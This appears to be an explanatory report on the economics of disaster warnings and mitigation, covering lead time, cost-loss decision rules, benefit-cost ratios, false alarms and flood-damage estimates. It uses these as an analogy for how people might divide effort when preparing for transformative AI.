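# Warning Lead Time, Pre-Disaster Mitigation and Preparing for Transformative AI

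## What warning time, mitigation and response mean

Disaster economics is the study of what floods, storms, earthquakes and similar events cost, and of how much people can save by acting before and after they strike. Much of it concerns how a household, town or government should divide its limited money and time, and in particular how much to spend on preparation while no disaster is in sight and how much to keep for response once one is on its way. People who expect advanced artificial intelligence to bring large and sudden changes face a similar question, and disaster research is one of the few sources of measurements they can consult.

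### One house on a river

If a house stands beside a river that sometimes floods, its owner can raise the house onto higher foundations years before any particular flood. This is *mitigation*, which means lasting measures, taken before any particular disaster is in sight, that reduce damage whether or not a warning comes. The raised floor stays dry even if the water arrives at night while everyone is asleep.

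Official definitions of mitigation are broader. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, applies the word to any lessening of a hazard's adverse impacts, including through public awareness and social policy as well as hazard-resistant construction. *Definition of Mitigation*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), is illustrated with a picture of a raised home, but it also includes efforts to reduce future risks after a disaster has happened. Climate policy uses the word differently, to mean reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

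The owner can also plan which furniture to take upstairs and where to park the car, put a trolley in the garage, and rehearse the plan once with her family. These steps are *readiness*, meaning the plans, training, equipment and knowledge, arranged in advance, that let people use a warning when it comes. The UN glossary has a similar term, "preparedness". UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017) includes contingency plans, stockpiles, evacuation arrangements and field exercises under that term, and uses "readiness" for the ability to respond quickly and appropriately. Mitigation and readiness together make up *preparation*, which is everything done before a warning.

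Then the river rises and a warning reaches the house. The owner carries the furniture upstairs and drives the car to high ground. This is *response*, which is action taken once a warning has come or the harm has begun. UNDRR's *Response* (2017) likewise counts action taken directly before a disaster. Afterwards she repairs the walls, claims on her insurance and rebuilds what the water destroyed, which is *recovery*. The boundary between response and recovery is loose, as UNDRR concedes, because response measures such as temporary housing and emergency water supplies can go on for months. Recovery can also include mitigation. UNDRR's *Recovery* (2017) includes the aim to "build back better", and if the owner rebuilds on higher foundations, part of the repair bill pays for protection against the next flood.

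These categories interact, which matters for how to divide the money. Suppose a flood would do 100,000 dollars of damage, and that with a warning the owner could save 15,000 dollars' worth of furniture. If she has already raised the house above the water, the warning saves her almost nothing, so mitigation partly replaces warnings. Readiness, such as having a plan, makes a warning worth more and is worth little without one. Adding separate estimates of the savings from raised houses and from flood warnings would therefore count some of the same furniture twice.

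### Where the time goes

*Lead time* is the time between a warning reaching those who can act on it and the start of the harm. It is shorter than the time for which the danger was, in principle, foreseeable. The National Hydrologic Warning Council's *Flood management benefits of USGS streamgaging program* (2006), a study of the river gauges that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs, defines the maximum potential warning time for a flood as the time from when rain first becomes detectable or predictable to when the river passes the level at which it does damage. Part of that time is used up while data are collected and transmitted, forecasters evaluate them, people are notified, and those people decide what to do.

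With invented but plausible numbers: rain starts at noon, and the river will reach the house at ten in the evening. The gauges and the forecasters between them use up three hours, and the warning takes another hour to get to the owner. It is now four o'clock. Her lead time is six hours, out of a maximum of ten. If she spends an hour wondering whether to believe it, she has five hours left for the furniture. (The Council calls what remains the "actual mitigation time", although the action that fills it is response in the sense used above.)

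There are several ways to lengthen those five hours, at very different costs. Forecasting the rain before it falls allows an earlier warning. Faster gauges and a better phone list get the warning to the owner sooner. A rehearsed plan saves the hour the owner would otherwise spend wondering what to do, so readiness is sometimes a cheap substitute for better science. Nobody can control where the storm falls or how wet the soil is, and a storm close to the house or over saturated soil leaves less time than one at the far end of the valley over dry ground.

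Earthquakes are the extreme case of short warning. Early warning systems detect the first waves of an earthquake that has already begun and try to send a message that arrives before the shaking. McGuire, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Warning Times from the ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System*, examined the USGS system for the American West Coast using past alerts and simulated earthquakes. The first message goes out roughly 4 to 20 seconds after the earthquake starts, so there is always a zone around the epicentre with no warning. In most earthquakes in the Pacific Northwest, people who feel strong shaking would get a few seconds of warning. In offshore earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, they would get seconds to tens of seconds, and only people far from the epicentre might get 50 to 80.

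A newer study found longer warning times, but for weak shaking, which does little harm. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examined a magnitude 6.2 earthquake off Türkiye in 2025, in which Google's phone alerts reached over 16 million users. The median warning was 56 seconds and the longest was 150, with less for people nearer the source. These figures are compatible with the earlier ones because the two sets measure the time to different things, and only the time to damaging shaking is lead time in the strict sense.

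| Hazard | Typical lead time | What limits it | What a household can do in the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Seconds; none near the epicentre | Sensors can detect only an earthquake that has already begun | Drop to the floor, take cover and hold on |
| Tornado | Minutes | Forecasters usually warn when radar or a spotter shows a tornado forming | Go to a basement or safe room |
| Flood | Hours to days; less on small streams | The time water takes to run off the land, plus any forecast of the rain | Move furniture and cars, or leave |
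| Hurricane | Days | Uncertainty about the storm's path and strength | Board up windows, buy supplies, evacuate |

The right-hand column shows why the division between preparation and response differs so much by hazard. Nobody can strengthen a wall in eight seconds, so when the lead time is that short, mitigation has to provide almost all the protection for buildings. A warning can mainly prevent injuries and set off automatic measures such as slowing trains. Preventing injuries is still useful. McGuire and colleagues report that about 400 people were hurt in the 2001 Nisqually earthquake in Washington State, mostly in falls, often while trying to get out of a building. A hurricane, by contrast, leaves time for most of what a household could do at short notice.

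### Earlier warnings and more accurate warnings

Lead time measures how early a warning comes. Accuracy is a separate matter, and one common measure of it is the *false alarm ratio*, the share of warnings that are not followed by the event. If a forecasting office issues ten flood warnings and the river stays within its banks after seven of them, the ratio is 0.7. The ratio leaves out floods that came with no warning, so an office could bring it close to zero by warning only once flooding had begun.

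At any given level of forecasting skill, earlier warnings are less accurate. USGS's *Earthquake early warning* describes this tradeoff for earthquakes. Sending alerts at the first sign of weak shaking gives people more time, but many of those alerts will be for earthquakes that never become damaging. Waiting until damaging shaking looks likely loses much of that time. ShakeAlert sends its alerts early, so many people who get them will never feel strong shaking.

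Better science eases the trade-off. A new radar or a denser network of gauges lets forecasters warn earlier with the same number of false alarms, or warn at the same time with fewer, and they usually do some of both. A study that compares damage before and after the new equipment therefore measures the combined effect of both improvements, and their separate effects are hard to estimate.

Accuracy also includes how specific a warning is. An owner who hears only "moderate flooding" does not know whether to empty the cellar or the whole ground floor. The National Hydrologic Warning Council reports a forecaster's account from Ohio, where a funding shortage had shut down some river gauges. During six floods between 1996 and 2005, the National Weather Service could tell people only to expect "minor", "moderate" or "major" flooding, instead of forecasting how high the river would rise. Residents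 knew what each height meant for their own street, but without a height forecast they suffered damage that they might have avoided. After these floods, emergency managers and residents arranged the money to switch the gauges back on. This is one person's recollection, and it gives no dollar figure for the damage.

The Council drew the lesson that an inaccurate forecast does not truly add lead time. This seems a sensible rule for flood managers, but it makes accuracy part of the definition of lead time, which makes it harder for economists to separate the value of extra time from the value of accuracy. A saving credited to "six more hours" may come partly from forecasts being right more often.

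### What a dollar of protection returns

To compare raising the house with other uses of the money, economists use the *benefit-cost ratio*, which is the present value of the losses a measure is expected to avoid divided by the present value of its cost. According to FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a project is cost-effective if its ratio is 1.0 or greater. The Stafford Act, the main US law on federal disaster aid, requires FEMA to ensure that the mitigation projects it funds are cost-effective, according to the research organisation RAND.

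Suppose that raising the house costs 10,000 dollars, paid at once, and prevents a loss of 100,000 dollars that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. (Raising a real house usually costs a good deal more; the round numbers are for the arithmetic.) The expected saving is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 dollars a year, or 50,000 dollars over 50 years. But most people would rather have a dollar now than in 2070, and money in hand today can earn a return in the meantime. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which future savings are marked down to compare them with costs paid today. At a rate *r*, a saving of 1,000 dollars in year *t* has a present value of 1,000 / (1 + *r*)^*t*, and 50 years of such savings add up to

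1,000 × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−50] / *r*.

| Discount rate | Value today of the saving in year 50 | Value today of all 50 years | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | $1,000 | $50,000 | 5.0 |
| 3 percent | $228 | $25,730 | 2.6 |
| 7 percent | $34 | $13,801 | 1.4 |

Every row assumes the same river, house and construction cost. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent cuts the benefit-cost ratio by 46 percent. If the work cost 20,000 dollars, it would pass FEMA's test at 3 percent, with a ratio of 1.3, and fail at 7 percent, with a ratio of 0.7.

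FEMA at one point lowered its discount rate from 7 to 3.1 percent so that states, tribes and local governments could more easily show that their projects were cost-effective, according to *FEMA Streamlines Benefit-Cost Analysis in Hazard Mitigation Grant Programs*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM). The White House budget office restored the 7 percent rate on April 8, 2025, and the change applied to every mitigation project FEMA had not yet awarded by that day, according to ASFPM's *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*. *Mitigation Saves* (2020), the National Institute of Building Sciences' summary of the largest American study of the subject, lists whether 7 percent makes "economic and ethical sense" as an open question.

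The choice of discount rate also affects the balance between preparation and response. Raising a house costs money now and prevents losses over decades, so a high rate greatly reduces the present value of its benefits. Carrying furniture upstairs takes an afternoon and prevents losses the same night, so no plausible rate makes any difference to its value.

The ratio is an average over many houses or many possible futures. The chance that no such flood comes in 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, so this owner will more likely than not spend her 10,000 dollars and never see a return. The ratio also depends on what would have happened if she had not raised the house. If a warning would have let her save 15,000 dollars of furniture anyway, raising the house prevents a loss of only 85,000 dollars, and the ratio at 3 percent falls from 2.6 to 2.2.

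The *average return* is what all the money spent so far has saved per dollar. The *marginal return* is what the next dollar would save, and decisions about where to spend that dollar should be based on it. The National Institute of Building Sciences gives a headline ratio of 6 to 1 for federal mitigation grants. It estimates that building new houses one foot above the 100-year flood level (the level a river has a 1 percent chance of reaching in any year) also saves about 6 dollars per dollar, but that going from one foot to five saves about 5 dollars per additional dollar.

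### Why compare disasters with AI

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Crunch time* is the period just before it, when people must quickly make the decisions that shape its outcome. People who want a good outcome have to divide their effort much as the owner of the house does. They can pay for research, train people and build institutions now, or they can keep money and staff free for crunch time, when they will know more about the AI systems. No crunch time has ended yet, so nobody can measure what earlier notice or earlier spending saves. This report compares transformative AI with floods and storms because decades of such measurements exist for them, but it is an open question how far the comparison holds for an event that has never happened before.

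## Decision models of when to act on a forecast

Someone who hears a forecast has to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify the cost of protecting against it. Meteorologists analyse this choice with the *cost-loss model*, which uses the cost of protection, the loss it would prevent and the probability of the event. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, credits the early studies to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published them in 1966 and 1977, and researchers still use the model.

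### The cost-loss rule

Protective action costs *C*. If the event happens and nobody has acted, the loss is *L*. In the simplest model, action prevents the whole loss.

| | The event happens | It does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Act | *C* | *C* |
| Do nothing | *L* | 0 |

Acting costs *C* whatever happens. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. So it pays to act when *pL* is greater than *C*, which is the same as

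*p* > *C* / *L*.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If he cries wolf, six villagers each lose an hour's work at 10 dollars, so *C* is 60 dollars. If a wolf comes and nobody runs to help, it kills three sheep at 200 dollars each, so *L* is 600 dollars. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. If the chance is just over 10 percent each time, about nine alarms in ten will be false, and the villagers will still be better off than if he had kept quiet.

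Action usually prevents only part of the loss. *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning* (Verkade and Werner, 2011) splits the loss into an avoidable and an unavoidable part. The unavoidable part is the same whether or not one acts, so acting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* divided by the avoidable loss. Suppose the owner of the house by the river could save 15,000 dollars' worth of furniture by carrying it upstairs, and the work costs her the equivalent of 300 dollars. She should start when the flood probability exceeds 2 percent, regardless of how much the water would damage her walls.

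The same forecast is worth different amounts to different people. *Decisions decisions*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, measures this value on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is a forecast no more useful than knowing how often the event happens in the long run. Someone whose protection is nearly free should always act, and someone whose protection costs almost as much as the loss it prevents should hardly ever act, so a forecast changes little for either.

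Forecasters need much more skill for warnings of rare events to be worth following. Stephenson calculates how much better than chance warnings must be before following them beats never acting. If acting costs a tenth of the loss and the event happens on one day in 30, the share of event days with a warning must be at least 3.2 times the share of quiet days with one. If the event happens on one day in 1,000, the same formula gives a minimum ratio of 111.

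### Waiting for a better forecast

The basic rule assumes a single decision, but a mayor watching a hurricane gets a new forecast every few hours. Each forecast is usually more accurate than the last, but she can do less as the storm gets closer. *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, a conference paper by Regnier and Harr of the US Naval Postgraduate School, models this as a choice between protecting and waiting that recurs every six hours. The adjusted rule is to prepare when *C* is less than *pL* minus the value of waiting. Regnier and Harr calculate the value of waiting by finding the best choice at the last moment when anyone could act, then working backwards one forecast at a time.

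In a hypothetical two-step example, a coastal town can prepare for a hurricane for 10 million dollars, and a strike would cost 100 million if the town were unprepared.

Three days ahead, the probability of a strike is 8 percent, and preparing would avoid the whole loss of 100 million. Acting then saves 0.08 × 100 = 8 million on average and costs 10 million, so it is 2 million worse than never acting.

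One day ahead, a sharper forecast will have a one in five chance of putting the probability at 40 percent, and will otherwise put it at zero. (These average to 8 percent, consistent with the earlier forecast.) By then the town can avoid only half the loss, or 50 million. If the probability is 40 percent, acting saves 0.4 × 50 = 20 million and costs 10 million, for a net gain of 10 million. If it is zero, the town does nothing. Waiting therefore nets 0.2 × 10 = *2 million* on average.

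So the town should wait, even though waiting halves what it can save. If the probability three days ahead were 12 percent, and the later forecast would still be either 40 percent or zero, the town would act under the basic rule, since 12 is more than 10. But acting early nets 2 million, while waiting nets 3 million. With these numbers, acting early is better only if the starting probability is above 13.3 percent.

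Having later forecasts matters much more than planning around them in advance, which adds less than this may suggest. A mayor who ignored the value of waiting would also hold off at 8 percent, because that is below the basic threshold of 10 percent, and would act a day ahead if the probability rose to 40 percent. She would go wrong only between 10 and 13.3 percent, by acting when she should wait. *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) makes a similar comparison, using a model of hurricane movement built from historical tracks. In its examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, decision-makers who anticipated better forecasts saved up to 8 percent compared with those who reapplied the basic rule at each update.

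### What readiness is worth

Now suppose the town has paid to rehearse the evacuation, sign contracts with bus companies and store plywood near the houses that need it, so with one day's notice it can avoid 80 percent of the loss instead of 50. If the probability rises to 40 percent, acting saves 0.4 × 80 = 32 million and costs 10 million, for a gain of 22 million. The expected gain from waiting is now 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 million, which is 2.4 million more per threat than without these preparations.

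If a threat like this comes once in five years, that figure implies that readiness saves an average of 480,000 dollars a year. Over 50 years, those savings have a present value of about 12.4 million dollars at a 3 percent discount rate, or 6.6 million at 7 percent, which is the most the town should pay for readiness.

Readiness also adds more here than perfecting the one-day forecast would. With a perfect forecast one day ahead, the unready town would act only before real strikes and would net 0.08 × (50 − 10) = 3.2 million. That is 1.2 million more than with the imperfect forecast, or half of what readiness adds. A perfect forecast three days ahead would be worth 7.2 million, but nobody can make one.

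Small amounts of readiness can be worth nothing. If the town could avoid only 10 percent of the loss in one day, acting on a 40 percent forecast would save an average of 4 million dollars and cost 10 million, so the town would be right to do nothing. That would still be true if it could avoid 20 percent. Late action is worth its cost only when the avoidable share exceeds 25 percent, and each percentage point above that is worth 80,000 dollars per threat. Models of when to spend on AI safety have a similar structure, though the resources are money or staff instead of plywood.

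### Why earlier warnings bring more false alarms

If the town evacuates three days ahead, when the probability of a strike is 8 percent, 92 of every 100 evacuations will be for storms that miss, compared with 60 if it waits until the probability is 40 percent. A forecaster who wants to warn of nearly every strike has to do so at lower probabilities when the storm is further away, which means more false alarms.

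In *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, Regnier and Harr simulated 10,000 hurricane tracks and, for each lead time, set the warning threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of the storms that struck. For a preparation that needs 24 hours, false alarms made up 36 percent of all threatening storms at Norfolk and 48 percent at Miami. These figures are lower than the false alarm ratio, which counts only storms that prompted a warning. The difference between cities can matter more than the forecast probability. Suppose a strong hurricane is 36 hours away, with a 30 percent chance of hurricane-force winds. In Miami the forecast is unlikely to improve much for at least 12 hours, so ordering an evacuation at once could make sense. In Norfolk it is likely to improve a great deal in that time, so waiting could make sense.

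Cutting the time that preparation takes lets officials decide later, on better information. Regnier and Harr found that this reduced false alarms only when preparation took less than about 40 hours. But Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, found that for some regions where evacuation takes 48 to 72 hours, each six hours saved can cut the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent. The later result deserves more weight because it uses the National Hurricane Center's real forecasts from 2014 to 2018, while the earlier one relied on a simple model, based only on past storm tracks, that Regnier and Harr described as having very low skill.

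Verkade and Werner studied flood warnings on the White Cart Water, a small, fast-rising river that runs into Glasgow. They compared nearly 11 years of reconstructed forecasts with what the river did, and estimated how much damage residents could avoid with each extra hour of warning. The last column of the table applies their formulas to a resident for whom acting costs a tenth of the loss it avoids.

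| Lead time | Avoidable damage per year, perfect forecasts | Correct warnings | Missed floods | False alarms | Net saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £7,824 | 10 | 2 | 0 | £5,900 |
| 2 hours | £10,055 | 10 | 4 | 2 | £6,300 |
| 3 hours | £10,566 | 6 | 9 | 2 | £3,700 |
| 4 hours | £35,221 | 7 | 7 | 2 | £15,300 |
| 5 hours | £44,782 | 8 | 6 | 2 | £22,400 |
| 6 hours | £44,782 | 6 | 9 | 3 | £15,200 |

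In Verkade and Werner's study, the best lead time was five hours. With a sixth hour, residents could save nothing more and the forecasts were worse. One-hour warnings were best for people whose cost of acting was above roughly 80 percent of the avoidable loss, because a false alarm costs them so much. The counts are small, which is probably why three-hour forecasts look worse than five-hour ones. Verkade and Werner also ran their model on the rain that actually fell. Real forecasters have to predict the rain, so the longer lead times probably look better in the study than they would in practice.

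### When people stop responding

Under the basic rule, a false alarm costs only the money spent on acting, but false alarms can also make people less likely to heed later warnings, as in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Roulston and Smith add this to the model by letting the share of people who comply, *q*, depend on the probability at which forecasters warn, *w*. In their simplest version the two are equal, so if forecasters warn at 10 percent, 10 percent of people act, and if they warn only when certain, everyone does. If every forecast probability from 0 to 100 percent is equally common and acting costs little compared with the loss, the best threshold is the one that maximizes *w* − *w*³, which is 1/√3, or about 58 percent.

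This is close to the 60 percent threshold that the UK Met Office used at the time for its early warnings of severe weather. Severe storms do so much damage compared with the cost of preparing that the threshold would be much lower under the basic rule. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify the higher one.

Changing the threshold recovers only part of the savings lost to distrust. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, Roulston and Smith's formula gives a best threshold of 59 percent. Warnings at that level save about four times as much as warnings at 10 percent, but only about 40 percent of what they would save if everyone complied. For rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms, they found that adjusting the threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5 percent, because these users act only on near-certain forecasts, which are rare. In those cases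 it would help more to persuade people that reasonable warnings are often false alarms.

The equation linking compliance to the threshold is an assumption. Roulston and Smith say the real relationship is poorly understood, and economists have since tried to measure how false alarms affect casualties.

### When protection replaces a warning

The overlap between a raised house and a flood warning has a parallel in insurance. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished *self-insurance*, which makes a loss smaller (such as sprinklers), from *self-protection*, which makes it less likely (such as better locks). According to *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich's survey of later research, Ehrlich and Becker showed that bought insurance and self-insurance are *substitutes*, so when insurance gets more expensive, people buy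 less of it and spend more on limiting the damage. Insurance and self-protection, however, can be *complements*, meaning that having one makes people want more of the other, for example when insurers charge less to customers who lower their risk.

Responding to a warning also reduces a loss, so it should be a substitute for other measures that reduce the same loss. For example, suppose the hurricane town strengthens its buildings, which halves the loss from a strike to $50 million, and a warning still lets it avoid half of the remaining loss. The table gives the expected cost per threat in millions of dollars, excluding what the town spent on strengthening and readiness.

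| | Ordinary buildings | Strengthened buildings | Saving from strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast after day three | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One-day forecast | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| One-day forecast and readiness | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Strengthening saves five times as much in a town with no later forecast as in one with a forecast and readiness. The forecast on its own is worth 2 million to the town with ordinary buildings and nothing to the town with strong ones, where acting costs 10 million and saves at most 10 million. Readiness and the forecast are complements, since readiness is worth nothing without the forecast because the town never acts at a probability of 8 percent.

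Strengthening buildings reduces the value of a warning when both protect the same things. If strengthening protects the walls and the warning gives people time to move their cars, each keeps its full value. Some lasting construction makes warnings more valuable. A tornado safe room is useful mainly to people who reach it in time, and a wider evacuation road allows a mayor to wait for another forecast before ordering an evacuation.

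Courbage and colleagues report that more cautious people always spend more on self-insurance if it is certain to work. If it might fail, they may spend less, because the worst outcome is to pay for protection and suffer the loss anyway. This could happen to a family that buys storm shutters but gets no warning to close them before a storm.

Predicted spending on protection also depends on when people pay for it. Suppose the chance of loss is one half. In models where people pay for protection and benefit from it at the same time, someone who saves more when the future is uncertain spends less on reducing that chance than someone indifferent to risk. In models where people pay first and benefit later, the same person spends more than someone indifferent to risk. The second kind of model is closer to preparing for a disaster, and Peter's *The economics of self-protection* describes a recent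 surge in research on it.

### Strong assumptions in the models

These models treat the probabilities as known. The mayor in the example also knows how much the forecast will improve, and the value of waiting depends entirely on that. At 12 percent three days ahead, she waits because waiting is worth 3 million and acting is worth 2 million. If the forecast is still 12 percent one day ahead, acting would cost 10 million and save an expected 6 million, so she does nothing and has lost the 2 million that acting earlier was worth. Regnier and Harr think the full calculation is unrealistic for most real decisions because it is so hard to quantify how forecasts will change and what delay will cost.

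The models also have a single decision-maker, who bears both the cost of acting and the loss. In a real evacuation, an official gives the order and thousands of households with different costs decide whether to follow it, often after seeing what their neighbours do. Forecasters who issue a warning without a probability implicitly choose one cost-loss ratio for everyone. Roulston and Smith conclude that forecasters who are not prepared to justify that choice should give only probabilities and let people decide for themselves. People would then need to know their own ratio and handle probabilities well, which Verkade and Werner think may take training.

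The loss is fixed too, at 100 million dollars whether the storm is weak or strong. Verkade and Werner count only direct damage to property and leave out deaths and injuries. The rule also minimises average cost, which suits a town that faces many similar threats and can bear the losses of a bad year. In Stephenson's example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30. Average losses were lowest when forecasters gave false warnings on 8 percent of quiet days, but the risk of very large losses was lowest at 23 percent. So people who mainly fear a very large total loss should accept more false alarms than the basic rule implies, while Roulston and Smith's distrustful public needs fewer.

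## Engineering estimates of what flood and earthquake warnings save

Decision models take the avoidable loss as given. In the hurricane example, the mayor knew that one day's notice would save half of what a strike would destroy. Engineers have tried to calculate that share for real places. They list what a building contains, judge which items people could protect in a given number of hours, and combine this with how often floods occur. Few of these calculations start from what households did in a real flood, so the estimates depend heavily on what the engineer assumes people will do.

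### The Day curve

The *Day curve* plots hours of flood warning against the share of damage that people can avoid. It is named after Harold Day, a civil engineer at Carnegie-Mellon University. His *Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation* (1970) calculated what warnings could save in homes along the Susquehanna River, which drains parts of New York, Pennsylvania and Maryland.

He began with tables from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had sorted the homes on the floodplain into 210 types and estimated the damage to each type at every height of water. For example, water three feet above the first floor of a large-value one-storey house with a basement would do $14,655 of damage. Of that, $6,750 was to the building's shell, which residents cannot move to higher ground.

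Day then went through the tables item by item and took out the damage to things people could move. With more than 24 hours' warning he assumed that they would move everything movable, and with 12 to 24 hours only part of it. This gave him a separate damage table for each length of warning. To get from a single flood to a yearly average, he multiplied the damage at each flood height by the chance of such a flood in any year, and added up the results. The yearly saving is therefore

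Σ *p*ᵢ × (damage without warning − damage with warning),

where *p*ᵢ is the yearly chance that the water reaches step *i* of the floodplain.

He did this for 116 reaches, or stretches of river. Without warning, floods would do an average of $3.04 million of damage a year to the homes along them.

| What households do | Warning needed | Damage avoided per year | Share of all damage | Cost of acting per year | Benefit-cost ratio |
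|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move everything movable | Over 24 hours | $918,000 | 30% | $173,000 | 5.3 |
| Move part of it | 12 to 24 hours | $678,000 | 22% | $128,000 | 5.3 |
| Keep water out with sandbags, plywood and a pump | Not specified | $1,200,000 | 39% | $910,000 | 1.3 |

Keeping the water out prevents the most damage but is barely worth its cost, mainly because Day assumed that every house with a basement would need a thousand-dollar pump.

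Day wrote in his abstract that about a third of the damage is avoidable, and that reliable warnings of 6 to 12 hours would secure at least two thirds of that third as net benefits. His tables do not quite support this. He modelled warnings of 12 to 24 hours. The partial move avoids 74 percent of what the full move avoids, but after subtracting the cost of the work, the net saving is 550,000 dollars, or 60 percent.

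His worksheets show why the curve rises steeply and then flattens. He estimated that putting the contents of that one-storey house back after a flood would take 22.5 hours of labour, and that getting them out would take three quarters as long, or about 17 hours. Two adults could therefore empty the house in about eight and a half hours. Every extra hour of warning up to that point saves something, and the first hours save the most because sensible people will carry out the most valuable things first. A second day of warning adds almost nothing, because only the walls, floors and furnace remain.

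The location of the homes matters as much as the warning time. In the low-lying Paxton Creek part of Harrisburg, moving everything would avoid half of the yearly damage. In Carbondale it would avoid none and cost 3,000 dollars a year. Floods there mostly seep into basements, and residents had already moved many of their belongings out of the basements for good, so a warning could no longer reduce the damage.

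All the figures in the table assume that every household responds. For four cities, Day instead assumed that between 25 and 75 percent of homeowners would act, with more acting on low ground that floods often, and the savings fell by 35 percent. He suspected that how well a community was organised might matter more than his estimates implied. He left out cars, deaths, businesses and the cost of false alarms, so his figures are not an estimate of the total value of a warning service.

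Day recorded that Weather Bureau staff counted warning time from the release of the forecast to the flood's peak, while other engineers counted from when the river filled its banks to the peak. Water reaches the lowest houses before the peak, so a "12-hour warning" can give their residents much less than 12 hours of lead time.

### How far the expert estimates disagree

Later engineers made similar estimates for other places. *Economic Value of Flood Forecasts and Early Warning Systems* (Van Houtven, 2024) reviews 66 studies from more than 15 countries, including several that estimate savings by hours of warning. Day and a colleague made such estimates for the Connecticut River in 1976, and Chatterton and colleagues did so for Nottingham in 1979. Carsell and colleagues made theirs in 2004 by asking 11 American flood specialists.

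| Estimate | Hours of warning | Share of damage avoidable | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham | 0.5 / 2 / 4 | 7% / 25% / 50% | Building and contents |
| Connecticut River | 6–8 / 12–24 | 26% / 36% | Building and contents |
| Susquehanna River | 12–24 / over 24 | 22% / 30% | Building and contents |
| American specialists | 6 / 12 / 48 | 24% / 39% / 49% | Contents only |

(Van Houtven gives 28 and 34 percent for the Susquehanna, a little above Day's own totals for the basin.)

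All four estimates rise with warning time, and the two that extend beyond a day show the gains flattening, but they differ on how much damage warnings prevent. The American specialists' figures look high only because they cover contents and leave out the building. If contents make up about half of all damage, as British researchers later assumed, 49 percent of contents is about 25 percent of the total. The Nottingham estimate, that four hours of warning prevents half of all damage, is harder to reconcile with the others. The same British researchers put everything movable at 21 percent of total damage, so they thought no amount of warning could save that much.

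Van Houtven points out that these numbers are also upper bounds, because they don't account for the obstacles that stop people from receiving, understanding or acting on a warning.

### The chain from potential savings to real ones

British researchers dealt with those obstacles by multiplying. Their formula, from 1991, starts with the most that people could save with a given amount of warning and reduces it at each step where something can go wrong:

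damage avoided = potential saving × reliability × availability × ability × effectiveness.

Tunstall, Tapsell and Fernandez-Bilbao (2006), in *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection*, define *reliability* as the share of people at risk who are warned early enough to act. *Availability* is the share of households with someone there to respond, *ability* is the share of those who are physically able to respond, and *effectiveness* is the share who then do something useful.

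Every factor is below one, so the product shrinks quickly. Four factors of 80 percent multiply to 41 percent. The British government's targets for its flood agency imply a product of about 50 percent, and Verkade and Werner used that figure for Glasgow. They found that even with perfect forecasts, a one-hour warning would cut expected yearly damage by 2 percent and a five-hour warning by 11 percent.

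Surveys found lower factors than the targets. A 1991 study of more than 1,200 flooded property owners put availability at 55 percent, ability at 75 percent and effectiveness at 70 percent. Their product is 29 percent, before allowing for warnings that arrive late or never.

Tunstall and colleagues tested the formula on new surveys of people flooded in the early 2000s, using 341 households for most of the analysis. They also describe a simpler version of the chain, from the official British manual for valuing flood damage. The example below applies it to a house facing 30,000 pounds of damage.

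| Step | Share kept | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| All potential damage | | £30,000 |
| Damage to contents | 52% | £15,600 |
| Contents that people can move | 41% | £6,396 |
| Households that receive a warning | 38% | £2,430 |
| Share saved with under 8 hours' warning | 55% | £1,337 |
| *or* share saved with more than 8 hours | 71% | £1,726 |

The warning system therefore prevents an average of 4.5 to 5.8 percent of the damage. This is at most a fifth of what Day calculated for similar houses and furniture in a valley where everyone responds and has more than a day's notice. Most of the difference comes from the households that never hear a warning and from the British estimate of how much people can move.

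The chain also shows that more effort would help most in reaching more households. Doubling the share of households that receive even a short warning adds 1,337 pounds, more than three times the 389 pounds added by moving a household from a short warning to a long one. Someone who knew only the Day curve would miss this and spend the money on longer forecasts.

### What people would have saved anyway

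The chain counts everything that warned households saved as a benefit of the warning, although people can see a river rising and save some belongings without one. In the survey by Tunstall and colleagues, households with a warning saved belongings worth an average of 2,373 pounds, and households with no warning of any kind saved 1,552 pounds' worth. Tunstall and colleagues suggest that the difference of 821 pounds, about a third of what the warned households saved, could be considered the true benefit of a warning.

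The same correction can be made in percentages. According to Van Houtven, unwarned households in these surveys avoided 45 percent of the damage to their movable belongings. Warned households avoided 55 or 71 percent, depending on how long they had, so the warning itself added 10 to 26 points. Putting these into the last step of the table, in place of 55 and 71, gives

£6,396 × 0.38 × 0.10 = £243, and £6,396 × 0.38 × 0.26 = £632.

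That is 0.8 to 2.1 percent of the original 30,000 pounds.

Extra lead time looks much better by this measure. Moving from a short warning to a long one still adds 389 pounds, while doubling the share of households with a short warning would add only 243 pounds. A short warning adds so little that a long one is now worth 2.6 times as much. The case for reaching more people before extending the lead time therefore depends on whether the estimate counts everything warned people save or only what the warning adds.

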